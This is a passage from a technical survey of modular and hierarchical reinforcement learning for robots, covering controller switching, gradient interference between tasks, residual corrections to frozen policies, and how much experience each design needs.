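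- OpHRL also observes the robot's own movement. For each pair of motions, Baek and colleagues tried 21 switching times in one simulator and checked the best candidates in another. OpHRL first learned to copy the selected times, then improved through reinforcement learning. Its reward penalized switches once there were more of them than boundaries between motions.

If the predictors disagree, BAT uses OpHRL for familiar motion and OpVQ-VAE for unfamiliar motion. It scores unfamiliarity by how improbable the recent codes would be in the training data. This rule also has hysteresis. BAT stops relying on OpHRL when the score rises above 2.69 and returns to it only when the score falls to 1.75.

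At each handover, BAT clears the incoming controller's history and sets its "previous action" to match the robot's current pose. It also adds a temporary offset $e$ to the new joint targets:

$$\tilde q(t) = q_{\text{new}}(t) + e(t), \qquad \ddot e + 2\sqrt{k}\,\dot e + k e = 0.$$

The offset starts as the joint's current position minus its new target. If the knee is at 0.2 and the new target is 0.8, the offset is −0.6, so the motor first receives a target of 0.2. The offset then shrinks to zero like a well-damped spring, at a speed set by $k$. BAT treats velocity targets the same way and gradually changes the stiffness of the joints. It stops the old controller at once and smooths only the new controller's targets, whereas the runner's blend mixes the two policies' actions.

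Baek and colleagues tested 650 training sequences, 70 new combinations of familiar motions, and 160 sequences of unseen motions. The last column gives the average number of switches per training sequence.

| Sequences completed (%) | Training | New combinations | Unseen motions | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAT | 85.2 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 1.43 |
| OpVQ-VAE alone | 77.8 | 65.7 | 70.6 | 1.04 |
| OpHRL alone | 80.8 | 68.6 | 41.3 | 1.54 |
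| Blend of both controllers | 66.8 | 57.1 | 58.8 | 0.37 |
| Simple learned selector | 66.8 | 47.1 | 36.9 | 0.37 |
| Option-critic | 48.8 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 0 |
| Decoupled controller alone | 52.2 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| Coupled controller alone | 29.2 | 28.6 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Hierarchical learning from reward alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.61 |

BAT completed far more sequences by switching between two controllers than either controller completed alone. But a selector trained on reward alone did worse than not switching at all. It changed controllers 6.6 times per sequence and never completed one. Option-critic never switched, an example of collapse, where one option runs for the whole episode.

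Having two predictors mainly protects BAT against the weaknesses of each. On unseen motions, OpHRL's success fell to 41.3%, while BAT and OpVQ-VAE differed by one sequence in 160. On new combinations, BAT and OpHRL differed by one sequence in 70. BAT had a clearer advantage on the training sequences.

These results are weaker evidence for choosing over blending. The simple selector had the same kind of input and training labels as the blend, and it used BAT's handover procedure. It matched the blend on the training sequences but did much worse on unseen motions. BAT's advantage may come from its better predictors rather than from choosing one controller at a time.

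The blend also mixed two controllers that had been trained separately, so it does not test a soft network trained as a whole. Joint training, as in CMoE, can shape the experts so that their mixtures are useful. In the four-legged robot tests by Affonso and colleagues, jointly trained experts did at least as well as a selector that knew the true terrain.

Baek and colleagues also compared BAT with SONIC, a controller that coordinates the whole body without switching. BAT completed 95.6% of 8,261 single motions and SONIC 91.0%. But when the researchers pushed the simulated robot, SONIC stayed upright in all 40 trials and BAT in 30. BAT selected the decoupled controller throughout the push tests, so it could be no more robust than that controller. On a physical humanoid, BAT switched consistently in three repetitions of each demonstration, but the researchers did not measure a success rate.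 They warn that when a controller follows a motion poorly on the real robot, the unfamiliar movement can disrupt OpHRL's choices.

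## Interference between tasks

Besides policies selecting different actions while the agent is running, conflicts can occur during training when two tasks require the same parameters to change in different directions. Dividing a network reduces this interference because the tasks share fewer parameters, but training on one task can then improve performance on another only through the parameters they still share.

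### Where two gradients meet

Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the losses of two tasks, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ their gradients with respect to all the agent's parameters. A training step of size $\eta$ on task A moves the parameters by $-\eta g_A$. If the step is small, the loss on task B changes by

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

When the inner product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is positive, practice on A also improves B. When it is negative, practice on A makes B worse, which is interference. Parameters that only one task uses add nothing to the inner product, so each design determines where the two gradients can meet:

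| Design | Where the gradients of two tasks meet |
|---|---|
| Selector over separately trained policies | Only in the selector, if it learns |
| Soft routing inside a network | In each module, depending on the weights, and in the router and any shared layers |
| Fixed base policy with a correction | Only in the residual policy |
| Undivided network | Everywhere |

A critic that serves all the tasks adds another meeting place to any of these designs.

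Suppose a soft router mixes the outputs of two modules, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for task A and 0.2 and 0.8 for task B. By the chain rule, a module's gradient is proportional to its weight. If $u_i^A$ and $u_i^B$ are the gradients that module $i$ would receive at full weight, then

$$g_A \cdot g_B = \sum_i w_i^A\, w_i^B\; u_i^A \cdot u_i^B.$$

If the conflict at full weight is the same in both modules, $u_i^A \cdot u_i^B = -c$, the total is

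$$-(0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8)\,c = -0.26\,c.$$

A single shared module would give $-c$ and two separate policies would give 0, so routing removes about three quarters of the conflict.

However, part of that reduction comes from smaller gradients. If all the full-weight gradients have the same length, the weights shrink task A's gradient to 0.91 of that length and task B's to 0.82. Relative to these shorter gradients, the conflict is $0.26 / (0.91 \times 0.82) \approx 0.35$ of its original size. If both tasks instead weight both modules at 0.5, the inner product halves but the angle between the gradients stays the same, so the tasks conflict as much as before and learn more slowly.

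The example also leaves out the rest of the network around the modules. In the soft modularization network of Yang and colleagues, all tasks share the router and the layers that encode the state. The routing weights do not scale down the tasks' gradients in these shared parts. Within the modules, the same factor of 0.26 also applies when the tasks' gradients agree, so routing weakens useful transfer as much as harmful interference, while separate policies eliminate both.

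### Three games, together and in sequence

Willi, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL settings*, tested how much of a network needs to be divided. They trained agents with PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The agents played Space Invaders, Breakout and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In one setting, the agent cycled through the three games, with one update on each. In the other, it played each game for 10 million steps before moving to the next, then repeated the sequence. The agent received no signal when the game changed.

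Each agent had three experts. The experiments compared four placements for them: as modules in the middle layer, in the last layer or in all three layers, or as whole networks. They also compared three kinds of routing: a fixed assignment of one expert to each game, learned soft routing with Soft MoE, and a learned router that picks one expert (top-1). Because each state entered as a single token, every expert in the Soft MoE received the full state, and the router weighted only the outputs.

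The table gives average normalized scores over ten seeds. The undivided network scored 0.63 when the games were together and 0.46 in sequence.

| Experts | Together: fixed | Together: soft | Together: top-1 | Sequence: fixed | Sequence: soft | Sequence: top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Last layer | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
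| All layers | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Whole networks | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

When the agent trained on the games together, only whole networks beat the undivided network. In this setting, soft routing matched a fixed assignment of experts to games without being given that assignment. When the agent trained on the games in sequence, soft routing scored well below the fixed assignment (0.53 against 0.67). During long blocks of one game, the router and the experts drifted toward that game, whereas the fixed assignment left the other two experts unchanged. After the second round of Breakout, the fixed assignment scored 0.34 and soft routing 0.13.

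Separate experts in the last layer did not protect the shared layers before them from interference. An agent with this design and a fixed expert assignment scored 0.95 on Space Invaders the first time and only 0.19 the second time. Willi and colleagues write that every placement with fixed experts beat the undivided network in sequence, but in their results, this placement scored slightly below the undivided network.

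The other two kinds of routing did best with whole networks, but top-1 routing with whole networks scored below the undivided network in both settings. Giving the soft router a label for the current game still left its score in sequence far below the 0.67 for fixed experts. Willi and colleagues report that the label slightly lowered the soft router's score, but the column headings in their table show the reverse, 0.53 with the label and 0.47 without.

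The order of the games also mattered. When Asterix came first and Space Invaders last, soft routing scored 0.40, the undivided network 0.37 and top-1 routing 0.20, while fixed experts reached 0.69. After Asterix, every agent except the one with fixed experts scored 0.01 on Breakout. These agents had never learned Breakout, so forgetting does not explain their low scores. Willi and colleagues suspect that the networks had overfitted to Asterix, whose observations look different from those of the other two games.

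They also found that when networks learned the tasks in sequence, an average of 62% of neurons were dormant in the undivided network, 39% with top-1 routing, 25% with soft routing and 17% with fixed experts. Top-1 routing scored lower than the undivided network despite having a smaller share of dormant neurons, and McLean and colleagues likewise found that this share predicted performance poorly on Meta-World.

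These results support separate networks more than they support the overlap formula. Three whole networks have about three times the parameters of the undivided network, and Willi and colleagues did not test an undivided network of that size. Fixed experts in all three layers should also leave the games sharing almost nothing, yet that agent scored only 0.52 when the games were together. Willi and colleagues attribute this to poorly tuned settings, so a low score in this table doesn't always mean the tasks interfered.

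### Interference inside one game

A task label can only separate tasks that someone has already distinguished. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) found in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* that different parts of a single game can interfere with each other, as separate tasks do.

Fedus and colleagues' clearest example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which rewards are rare. A Rainbow agent with a bonus for exploration reached a score of 6,600 and then stopped improving. They then trained a second agent that began every episode where the first had stalled. It had its own parameters, so nothing it learned could damage the first agent's play in the earlier rooms. The second agent reached scores of up to 14,500. It made progress whether it began as a copy of the first agent or with new random weights, so separating the two agents mattered more than resetting the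 weights.

Training the first agent for longer or giving it a larger network did not get it past 6,600. Its stored experience already included states beyond that point, so lack of exploration was not the obstacle. The agent apparently could not learn from those states without damaging the behavior that had brought it there.

Across all Atari games, a second Rainbow agent improved the score on 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. Doubling the first agent's training time gave a median gain of 3.3%, and doubling its network size gave at most 7.4%. For DQN, the median gain from a second agent was 17%.

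The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the second agent also gets all its practice at the difficult part of the game, an advantage that neither longer training nor a larger network gives the first agent. A second experiment avoids this problem. Fedus and colleagues divided each game into segments by score, trained a Rainbow agent on one segment, and measured how its prediction errors changed in the others. They held the prediction targets fixed, so any change came from the network's own updates. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the errors everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. In Breakout, training on later segments damaged predictions in earlier ones more than the reverse.

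Handing over from one agent to another at a set point in the game is a simple way of selecting between two complete policies. The experiment therefore shows a benefit of switching that does not depend on differences between tasks. But a router does not necessarily learn such a division by itself. When Willi and colleagues trained on one game at a time, whole networks with soft routing averaged 0.73, the same as the undivided network. The routed networks did better on Asterix and worse on Breakout.

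### Projecting the gradients

Another remedy leaves the network undivided and changes the gradients instead. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, point out that conflict alone is harmless, since a small step along the sum of the gradients still lowers the total loss. Whether it also lowers task B's own loss depends on

$$g_B \cdot (g_A + g_B) = g_A \cdot g_B + \|g_B\|^2.$$

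The combined step makes B worse only when the conflict exceeds $\|g_B\|^2$, which can happen only if A's gradient is longer than B's. When the loss surface also has high upward curvature, a step of realistic size helps A less and hurts B more than expected from the gradients. Yu and colleagues argue that tasks seriously hinder each other when conflicting gradient directions, unequal gradient lengths and high curvature occur together.

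Their method, PCGrad, removes the first condition. If $g_A \cdot g_B$ is negative, it subtracts from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B, \qquad g_B' = g_B - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|^2}\, g_A.$$

Suppose tasks A and B have gradients $g_A = (4, 0)$ and $g_B = (-1, 1)$, whose inner product is −4. Their plain sum is $(3, 1)$, which has an inner product of −2 with $g_B$, so a step along it makes B worse. PCGrad changes the gradients to $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$, which add up to $(2, 3)$. The inner product with $g_B$ is then 1, so B improves. The inner product with $g_A$ falls from 12 to 8, so A improves more slowly than it would with the plain sum.

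With more than two tasks, PCGrad compares each gradient with the others in random order, and a later subtraction can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* by projecting against the gradients of the other tasks jointly, and they report that this removes every conflict.

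Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad solved all the tasks in Meta-World's MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50, while a shared network and a multi-head network learned fewer than half. On a set of 20 image classification tasks, a routing network with PCGrad reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a routing network alone and 71% for a single network with PCGrad. But the Meta-World baselines look weak, since Yang and colleagues got 85% on MT10 in the same year from a multi-head network without gradient projection.

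### A better-tuned sum of losses

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested whether PCGrad and similar methods still help when the baseline is well tuned. Their baseline was a single network that minimized the plain sum of the task losses, with a larger replay buffer, a penalty on large policy weights, and rewards scaled by each task's standard deviation. They tuned the weight penalty separately for each competing method.

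On MT10 and MT50, no method did significantly better than the plain sum. PCGrad's average on MT50 was slightly higher, but well within the uncertainty. PCGrad also needs a separate gradient for every task, so one MT50 run took about nine days, compared with 15 hours for the plain sum. It should have a clearer advantage to justify that extra time, even though overlapping uncertainty ranges don't prove that the methods are equal and Kurin and colleagues did not tune any of them specifically for MT50.

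They also offer an explanation for PCGrad's earlier success. Its update is always a reweighted sum of the original gradients. In the example above,

$$(2, 3) = 1.25\,g_A + 3\,g_B,$$

so PCGrad mostly gives more weight to the task with the smaller gradient. Scaling the rewards can do much of the same job at almost no cost. McLean and colleagues' later results fit this explanation, since PCGrad's lead on MT50 shrank when Meta-World's new rewards put the tasks on similar scales.

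With more than two tasks, the random order also makes PCGrad's weights random, and Kurin and colleagues argue that this noise reduces overfitting. Their evidence comes from a related method, GradDrop, which randomly drops parts of the gradients where the signs differ between tasks. On a set of 40 image classification tasks, a version that dropped parts without checking the signs did about as well, which suggests that GradDrop's benefit did not come from resolving conflicts.

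*Recon* (2023), also from outside reinforcement learning, reports a different problem with methods that alter gradients. In its tests, they made conflicts only slightly less frequent, and sometimes more frequent. These methods correct each update, but the tasks still share the parameters where their gradients conflict. *Recon* instead finds the parameters with the most conflict and gives each task its own copy. This divides the network as a modular design does, but it chooses which parts to separate by measuring conflict.

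Large networks may need neither remedy. *PiKE* (2025) reports that the gradients of different tasks rarely conflict during the training of large language models, and that they mostly agree or are nearly perpendicular. In reinforcement learning, Nauman and colleagues found that conflicts became less common as their shared critic grew.

### What a frozen base protects

A frozen base policy can't forget, because training no longer changes its parameters. In any state, it outputs the same action, or the same distribution over actions, as when it was frozen. The agent can still get worse at an old task, because it executes the sum of the base action and a correction that keeps changing.

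Suppose the base policy outputs 0.80 on both stairs and ice, but the correct action is 0.80 on stairs and 0.74 on ice. The simplest residual policy adds the same number to the base policy's output everywhere. Training on ice moves this number to −0.06, which fixes the action on ice but makes the action on stairs wrong by 0.06. A network that can distinguish ice from stairs will do better, but the two tasks share most of its weights, so their gradients can still conflict.

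Limiting the size of a local correction also limits the damage that forgetting can do. If corrections stay between −0.10 and 0.10, forgetting can change the action in a given state by at most 0.20. A change of that size may be harmless when a robot is crossing open ground but large enough to make it miss a socket. The designer can also switch the correction off and recover the original policy exactly.

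Giving each task its own correction would remove this overlap, but the agent would need to know which correction to use. Gu and Wang (2026), in *LiMoDE*, show how an agent can forget which one to use. Their robot arm learns from demonstrations instead of rewards, but the parameters have the same structure. They first train a policy on 90 tasks and freeze it. For each new task, they add a small expert, a low-rank weight correction like LoRA, and freeze it once the robot has learned the task. A router combines two of these experts for each input.

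The router has to keep learning, because it must take each new expert into account. As it changes, it may start choosing the wrong experts for old tasks, even though those experts are intact. Gu and Wang therefore store some of the router's past inputs $e$ together with the weights $C_{\text{old}}(e)$ it gave the experts at the time. They then penalize any change in those weights:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|C_{\text{new}}(e) - C_{\text{old}}(e)\big\|^2.$$

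This takes 60.7 megabytes per task, compared with 1.4 gigabytes for storing full demonstrations. Gu and Wang still found some forgetting on all four sets of ten tasks they tested. Their measure of lost success on earlier tasks was between 5 and 18 percentage points, compared with 63 to 81 when the whole policy continued training on each new task. Freezing the router is not a good alternative, because it lowered success on new tasks by 5 to 8 points on the three sets where they tried it. They did not report how much the robot forgets without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from the penalty and how much from the frozen experts.

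### Modules that keep improving

Freezing old experts also prevents them from benefiting from later experience. In *Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition*, Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton (2022) let shared modules keep improving, but only after the agent has learned each new task. They argue that an agent's early attempts at a task are mostly wrong, so updating shared modules from the start would introduce many errors into them.

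Their main test has 64 tasks on a grid. Each combines one of four target colors, one of four kinds of object in the way, and one of four sets of controls (the command to turn left might move the agent forward, for instance). The network has four modules for each of these three parts, and a task uses one of each in a chain. This is hard routing with a choice that stays fixed for the whole task. The first few tasks each train their own modules. After that, every new task goes through three stages:

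1. The agent tries all 64 combinations of existing modules and keeps the one that earns the most reward.
2. It makes a copy of the chosen modules and trains the copy on the task with PPO, leaving the shared modules unchanged.
3. It updates the shared modules using stored experience from the new task and from earlier tasks that use the same modules. This stage involves no further interaction with the environment, and the algorithm favors actions that resemble those in the stored data, because value estimates for other actions are unreliable.

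The modular agents learned new grid tasks faster than separate agents and kept their performance on old ones. When Mendez and colleagues told the agent which modules belonged to each task, its performance on earlier tasks improved as it learned later ones. A non-modular network trained with a similar two-stage scheme also learned new tasks quickly, but it forgot the old ones. The modules had about 86,000 parameters in total, compared with 1.08 million for 64 separate networks.

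These tasks suit the method unusually well because the researchers built them from the same parts that the modules represent. Each module also received only the part of the state relevant to it, which requires knowing in advance how the problem divides.

The results were weaker on 48 simulated manipulation tasks, which combined four robot arms, four objects and three kinds of obstacle. The modular agents again learned faster than separate agents, but the third stage lowered their performance on the task they had just learned. Learning later tasks restored only part of that performance. The undivided network with the two-stage scheme forgot far more.

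Modules are only part of what prevents forgetting. When Mendez and colleagues gave the undivided network the same kind of update from stored experience, its performance also improved greatly. Tasks that share a module still change the same parameters, and the stored experience keeps the older tasks' gradients in the update.

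## How much experience each design needs

A selector or a correction can seem to learn quickly because the frozen policies it builds on already contain most of the skill. When a study reports that training took 200,000 steps, that figure often excludes the experience used to produce those policies. That experience may have come from trial and error, human demonstrations, or a program that could already do the task.

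| Design | What it starts with | What it still has to learn | Costs the step count may omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector over complete policies | The policies | When to run each one | Training every policy, and sometimes labels for the selector |
| Soft routing inside a network | Usually nothing | Modules, router and critic | Usually none |
| Fixed base policy with a correction | A working policy | The correction and its critic | Demonstrations or training for the base |
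| Undivided network | Usually nothing | Policy and critic | Any demonstrations or pretraining |

BAT's selector, for instance, needed labels from extra simulations.

Spreading the steps used to train a frozen base policy over several tasks is reasonable if the agent reuses the policy for those tasks. Suppose the base policy takes 1 million steps to train, each correction takes 200,000, and learning a task from scratch takes 800,000. For one task, the base policy and its correction take 1.2 million steps, so learning from scratch takes fewer. For two tasks, the base policy and corrections take 1.4 million steps, compared with 1.6 million from scratch, and the difference grows with each further task.

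Steps also differ in how much effort they take to collect. A simulated step takes almost none, while a minute on a physical robot may require a person to watch the robot, reset the scene and record whether it succeeded.

### When subproblems recur

One theoretical reason that dividing a problem can save experience is that the same subproblem may appear in many places. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that collects trash in a building. If many rooms have the same layout, whatever the robot learns in one applies to the others.

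They divide the states into subproblems, such as rooms. Let $M$ be the number of states in the largest subproblem, including the states just outside its exits, and let $K$ be the number of different types of subproblem. They measure *regret*, the total reward the agent loses during training compared with following the best policy from the start. With $|A|$ actions, $T$ episodes and about $H$ steps per episode, their agent's expected regret is at most

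$$\tilde O\big(H^{3/2}\, M\sqrt{K}\,\sqrt{|A|\,T}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. This assumes that the agent plans perfectly with what it has learned. An earlier bound for the same kind of agent without the division has the total number of states, $|S|$, in place of $M\sqrt{K}$.

Suppose there are 100 rooms of 18 states each, every room has two exits, and there are four types of room. Then $M = 20$ and $M\sqrt{K} = 40$, compared with $|S| = 1{,}800$, so the bound is 45 times smaller. Since the bound on average loss per episode falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the agent would need about 1/2,000 as many episodes to guarantee the same average loss.

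That comparison overstates the benefit of dividing the problem, because better bounds exist for undivided learners. The bound for UCBVI grows with $\sqrt{|S|}$, which is about 42 here, almost the same as the $M\sqrt{K}$ of 40. Division has a clear advantage in a larger building. With 10,000 rooms of the same four types, $\sqrt{|S|}$ rises to 424 while $M\sqrt{K}$ stays at 40.

The agent also has to know in advance where one room ends and the next begins, and which rooms are equivalent. It learns a model of the building in which equivalent rooms share their data, then plans with that model, without needing a separate policy for each room. The proof therefore supports exploiting repeated structure, which an undivided policy could also do.

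### A shorter horizon for the selector

Holding each choice for several steps also helps by leaving fewer decisions that might explain the final reward. In a 100-step episode, a policy that chooses every step makes 100 decisions, while a selector that holds each choice for ten steps makes ten. In the corridor example, holding choices let the value of the goal reach the start after two successes instead of ten.

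Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, put a number on this advantage. If the agent has $O$ ready-made options and makes $d$ decisions per episode on average, the ratio of its regret bound to UCBVI's is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{O\,d}{|A|\,H}}.$$

With four options, four actions and ten decisions in 100 steps, the ratio is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, so reaching the same guarantee takes about a tenth as many episodes.

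This calculation treats the options as free. If the agent has to learn them too, and the longest lasts a fraction $\alpha$ of the episode, the ratio to the best possible undivided result becomes

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{O\,d}{|A|\,H}} + C_2\sqrt{O\,\alpha^3}.$$

The coefficients $C_1$ and $C_2$ grow when the policies used during training rarely visit the states that the best policies visit. In the example, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and both coefficients equal to 1, the ratio is 0.38. If $C_1$ reaches 3, the guaranteed advantage disappears. Drappo and colleagues also assume that the best way to do each part of the task on its own is also the best way to do it within the whole task. This is true for a taxi, whose best route between two points doesn't depend on the rest of its job, but not for a robot that finishes one skill in a pose that makes the next one harder.

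*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for learning both levels at once. When the only reward is for reaching a goal, its bound on the number of episodes is smaller than that of a similar undivided algorithm by a factor equal to the number of rooms. The result assumes that all the rooms follow the same rules of movement, and that any room policy earning nearly the highest reward leaves the robot in nearly the same place as the best policy does. The second assumption can fail if one exit is worth 1 and another 0.99, because two policies can then be almost equally good but lead to different rooms. In that case, the selector can't rely on where its choices lead.

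In simulated buildings with rooms of 3 by 3 cells, the number of episodes needed by an algorithm that divides the task grew roughly with the square root of the number of rooms. The undivided algorithm needed far more episodes in large buildings and became too slow to run in buildings of 11 by 11 rooms. But dividing the task means the agent finds only the best policy that fits the division, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

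These proofs cover small problems with finitely many states, so they explain why a division might help a robot but don't predict how much. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers some experimental support. It found that a hierarchical agent outperformed undivided ones through better assignment of reward alone, with the benefits of exploration, generalization and transfer removed.

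### Preparing the critic for a correction

The strongest recent evidence about experience concerns corrections. Policy Decorator needed more than a million steps to learn a small correction to a good policy, which should be quick to learn. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the delay to the critic. Their method, DAWN, makes two changes to how the critic learns.

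The first change deals with the critic's random early estimates, which can push the correction away from behavior that works. Before training, DAWN runs the base policy alone for 20,000 steps and stores the results, and the critic then learns from these steps along with new ones. To test this, Ma and colleagues measured the gap between the critic's estimates and the returns the base policy had earned. The gap fell quickly and stayed small with the stored steps, but without them it shrank briefly and then grew. The agent without stored steps also never learned the hardest task, inserting a peg into a hole.

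Adding random noise to the base policy's actions during these first steps made the data more varied but didn't help, and on peg insertion it made learning collapse. The critic apparently needs accurate values near the base policy before it needs a wide range of experience.

The other problem is that the critic can easily miss the correction's effect, because it receives the sum of the base action and a correction that is often limited to about a tenth of the action range. DAWN adds *layer normalization*, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their spread. For example, the values 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9 become 0, 1.22 and −1.22. If a correction raises the first value to 10.1, a change of 1%, its normalized value rises from 0 to 0.71, which later layers can detect much more easily.

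With normalization, the critic's output responded about twice as strongly to changes in the correction. At one point in training on peg insertion, the corrected actions were almost identical to the base actions, but the critic's average estimates for the two differed clearly.

The size of the corrections may not be the whole explanation. Without layer normalization, peg insertion failed almost completely at every correction limit tested, from 0.05 to 0.4. If small corrections were the only problem, the largest limit should have helped. Layer normalization can also stop a critic from greatly overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

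DAWN reached a similar final success rate to earlier correction methods about five times faster, averaged over six simulated manipulation tasks with eight random seeds each. On peg insertion, it reached 90% success about six times faster than Policy Decorator. Removing either of DAWN's two changes slowed learning substantially. Policy Decorator introduces the correction gradually, but DAWN didn't need to, which suggests that the gradual schedule mainly protected the agent from a bad critic.

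The frozen base policies also needed training data. For three of the tasks, each base policy learned from 1,000 demonstrations by planning programs that could already do the task. If each demonstration lasted the full 200 steps allowed, the demonstrations total 200,000 steps, ten times as many as DAWN's warm-up. For the robot-hand tasks, each base policy learned from only 25 human demonstrations. DAWN's speedup over Policy Decorator is still a fair result, since both used the same base policies, but the experiments don't compare DAWN with learning a full policy.

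### Why pretraining the critic failed

If the critic needs to know the base policy's values, training it alone for a while seems an obvious solution. Ma and colleagues tried this with the same 20,000 steps, and it usually made learning slower. The cause lies in soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness. The critic learns toward the target

$$y = r + \gamma\big(Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi_{\text{res}}(a'_{\text{res}} \mid s')\big),$$

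where $a'$ is the full action in the next state $s'$, and $a'_{\text{res}}$ is the correction within it. To preserve the base policy's behavior, the residual policy starts with corrections that are near zero and hardly vary. Its probability density is then extremely high around zero, so the logarithm is large and the target falls.

If the logarithm is 200 and $\alpha = 0.01$, each future step subtracts 2 from the target before discounting. With $\gamma = 0.97$, these penalties add up to about −65. The reward in these tasks is −1 or 0 per step, so even a policy that always fails has a true value no lower than about −33, and the critic learns mostly the penalty.

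Automatic tuning makes this worse because SAC keeps raising $\alpha$ when a frozen residual policy can't become more random. Removing the entropy bonus during pretraining kept the values realistic but didn't speed up learning, because the critic had to switch to a different target when normal training began. Using four times as much data didn't help either.

Pretraining the critic had hardly shortened training for Silver and colleagues either. These results don't rule out that it could shorten training for algorithms without an entropy bonus.

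### ResFiT on simulated and physical robots

Learning from little experience matters most on a physical robot, where millions of steps are impractical. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents ResFiT, a method for this setting. ResFiT learns to correct a frozen imitation policy at every step, using only a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Half of each training batch comes from the original demonstrations and half from new experience. The critic has layer normalization, and the agent updates it several times for each new step.

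On a simulated task of putting a lid on a box, ResFiT needed 200,000 steps, while a correction trained with PPO needed 40 million. The 200-fold gain comes from reusing experience, not from the correction, which both methods used. ResFiT stores its experience and learns from it many times, whereas PPO learns from recent experience and then discards it.

Comparing ResFiT with RLPD, an algorithm that learns a full policy from demonstrations and new experience, is a fairer test of the design. Ankile and colleagues gave RLPD the same demonstrations, network design and training improvements as ResFiT, but no base policy. On the easiest task, moving a can, ResFiT took about 75,000 steps and RLPD about 150,000. When the task was to place a square nut over a peg, both exceeded 90% success within 150,000 steps. ResFiT's correction had a clear advantage only on three harder tasks with two arms, where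 the alternatives failed or took longer.

ResFiT's advantage in this comparison may come from its base policy's longer plans as much as from the smaller learning problem. The base policy planned several actions ahead, while the full policy chose one at a time. On the longest task, making coffee, every method without a multi-step plan failed.

On a physical humanoid with two five-fingered hands, ResFiT raised success at picking up a woolly ball from 14% to 64% after 134 attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot movement. Success at passing a package from one hand to the other rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts, or about 76 minutes. The base policies for the two tasks had already learned from about 1,000 and 900 demonstrations, respectively. In a later study with a different robot, each demonstration took 18 to 36 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 demonstrations would take 5 to 10 hours. A person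 also had to reset the scene and judge whether attempts succeeded.

### Exploring where the base policy is unsure

An agent may save experience by leaving the base policy alone wherever it already works. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the correction only when the base policy's uncertainty $u(s)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$:

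$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{base}} & \text{if } u(s) < \tau,\\ a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{res}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \tau = U e^{-t/D}.$$

$U$ is the starting threshold, $t$ counts training steps, and $D$ sets how quickly the threshold falls. If $D$ is 200,000, the threshold drops to 37% of its starting value after 200,000 steps and to 5% after 600,000. An overconfident base policy can therefore delay the correction, but the correction eventually applies almost everywhere.

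One measure of uncertainty is the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the demonstrations. The other is how much several separately trained base policies disagree about the action. In simulation, the method learned faster than Policy Decorator and an unguided correction on tasks that involved lifting a block, moving a can, placing a square nut and operating kitchen objects.

Dodeja and colleagues also compared the correction with DPPO, which fine-tunes all of a diffusion policy. On the can and kitchen tasks, the correction's performance dipped early but then improved faster than DPPO's. On the square nut task, where the base policy started out poor, the two methods did about equally well. DPPO improved slowly but steadily, so it may suit a robot that has to keep working while it learns.

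The method depends on the base policy being right when it is confident. In two versions of the kitchen task, the demonstrations included a lot of undirected play, so a state's familiarity was a poor guide to whether the base policy's action was useful. Guiding exploration by distance failed to improve on the base policy in these versions. Guiding it by disagreement between policies worked better, but this requires training several policies. It is also unclear how much guided exploration would add to DAWN, whose improved critic already made Policy Decorator's exploration schedule unnecessary.

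### Human takeovers with the time counted

A person can show the robot a useful correction so that it doesn't have to find one itself. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator take over a robot arm that is learning to correct an imitation policy. The agent learns to copy the difference between the operator's action and the imitation policy's action. It also receives a small penalty for each of the three actions just before a takeover, with the largest for the last.

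The comparison includes HIL-SERL, which uses takeovers to learn a full policy. Both methods started with 20 demonstrations and trained for 20 minutes on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on the others. The researchers repeated each run three times and tested every policy from the same 50 starting positions.

| Success (%) | Peg, easy | Peg, hard | Vent lid | Cable, 2 cameras | Cable, 3 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
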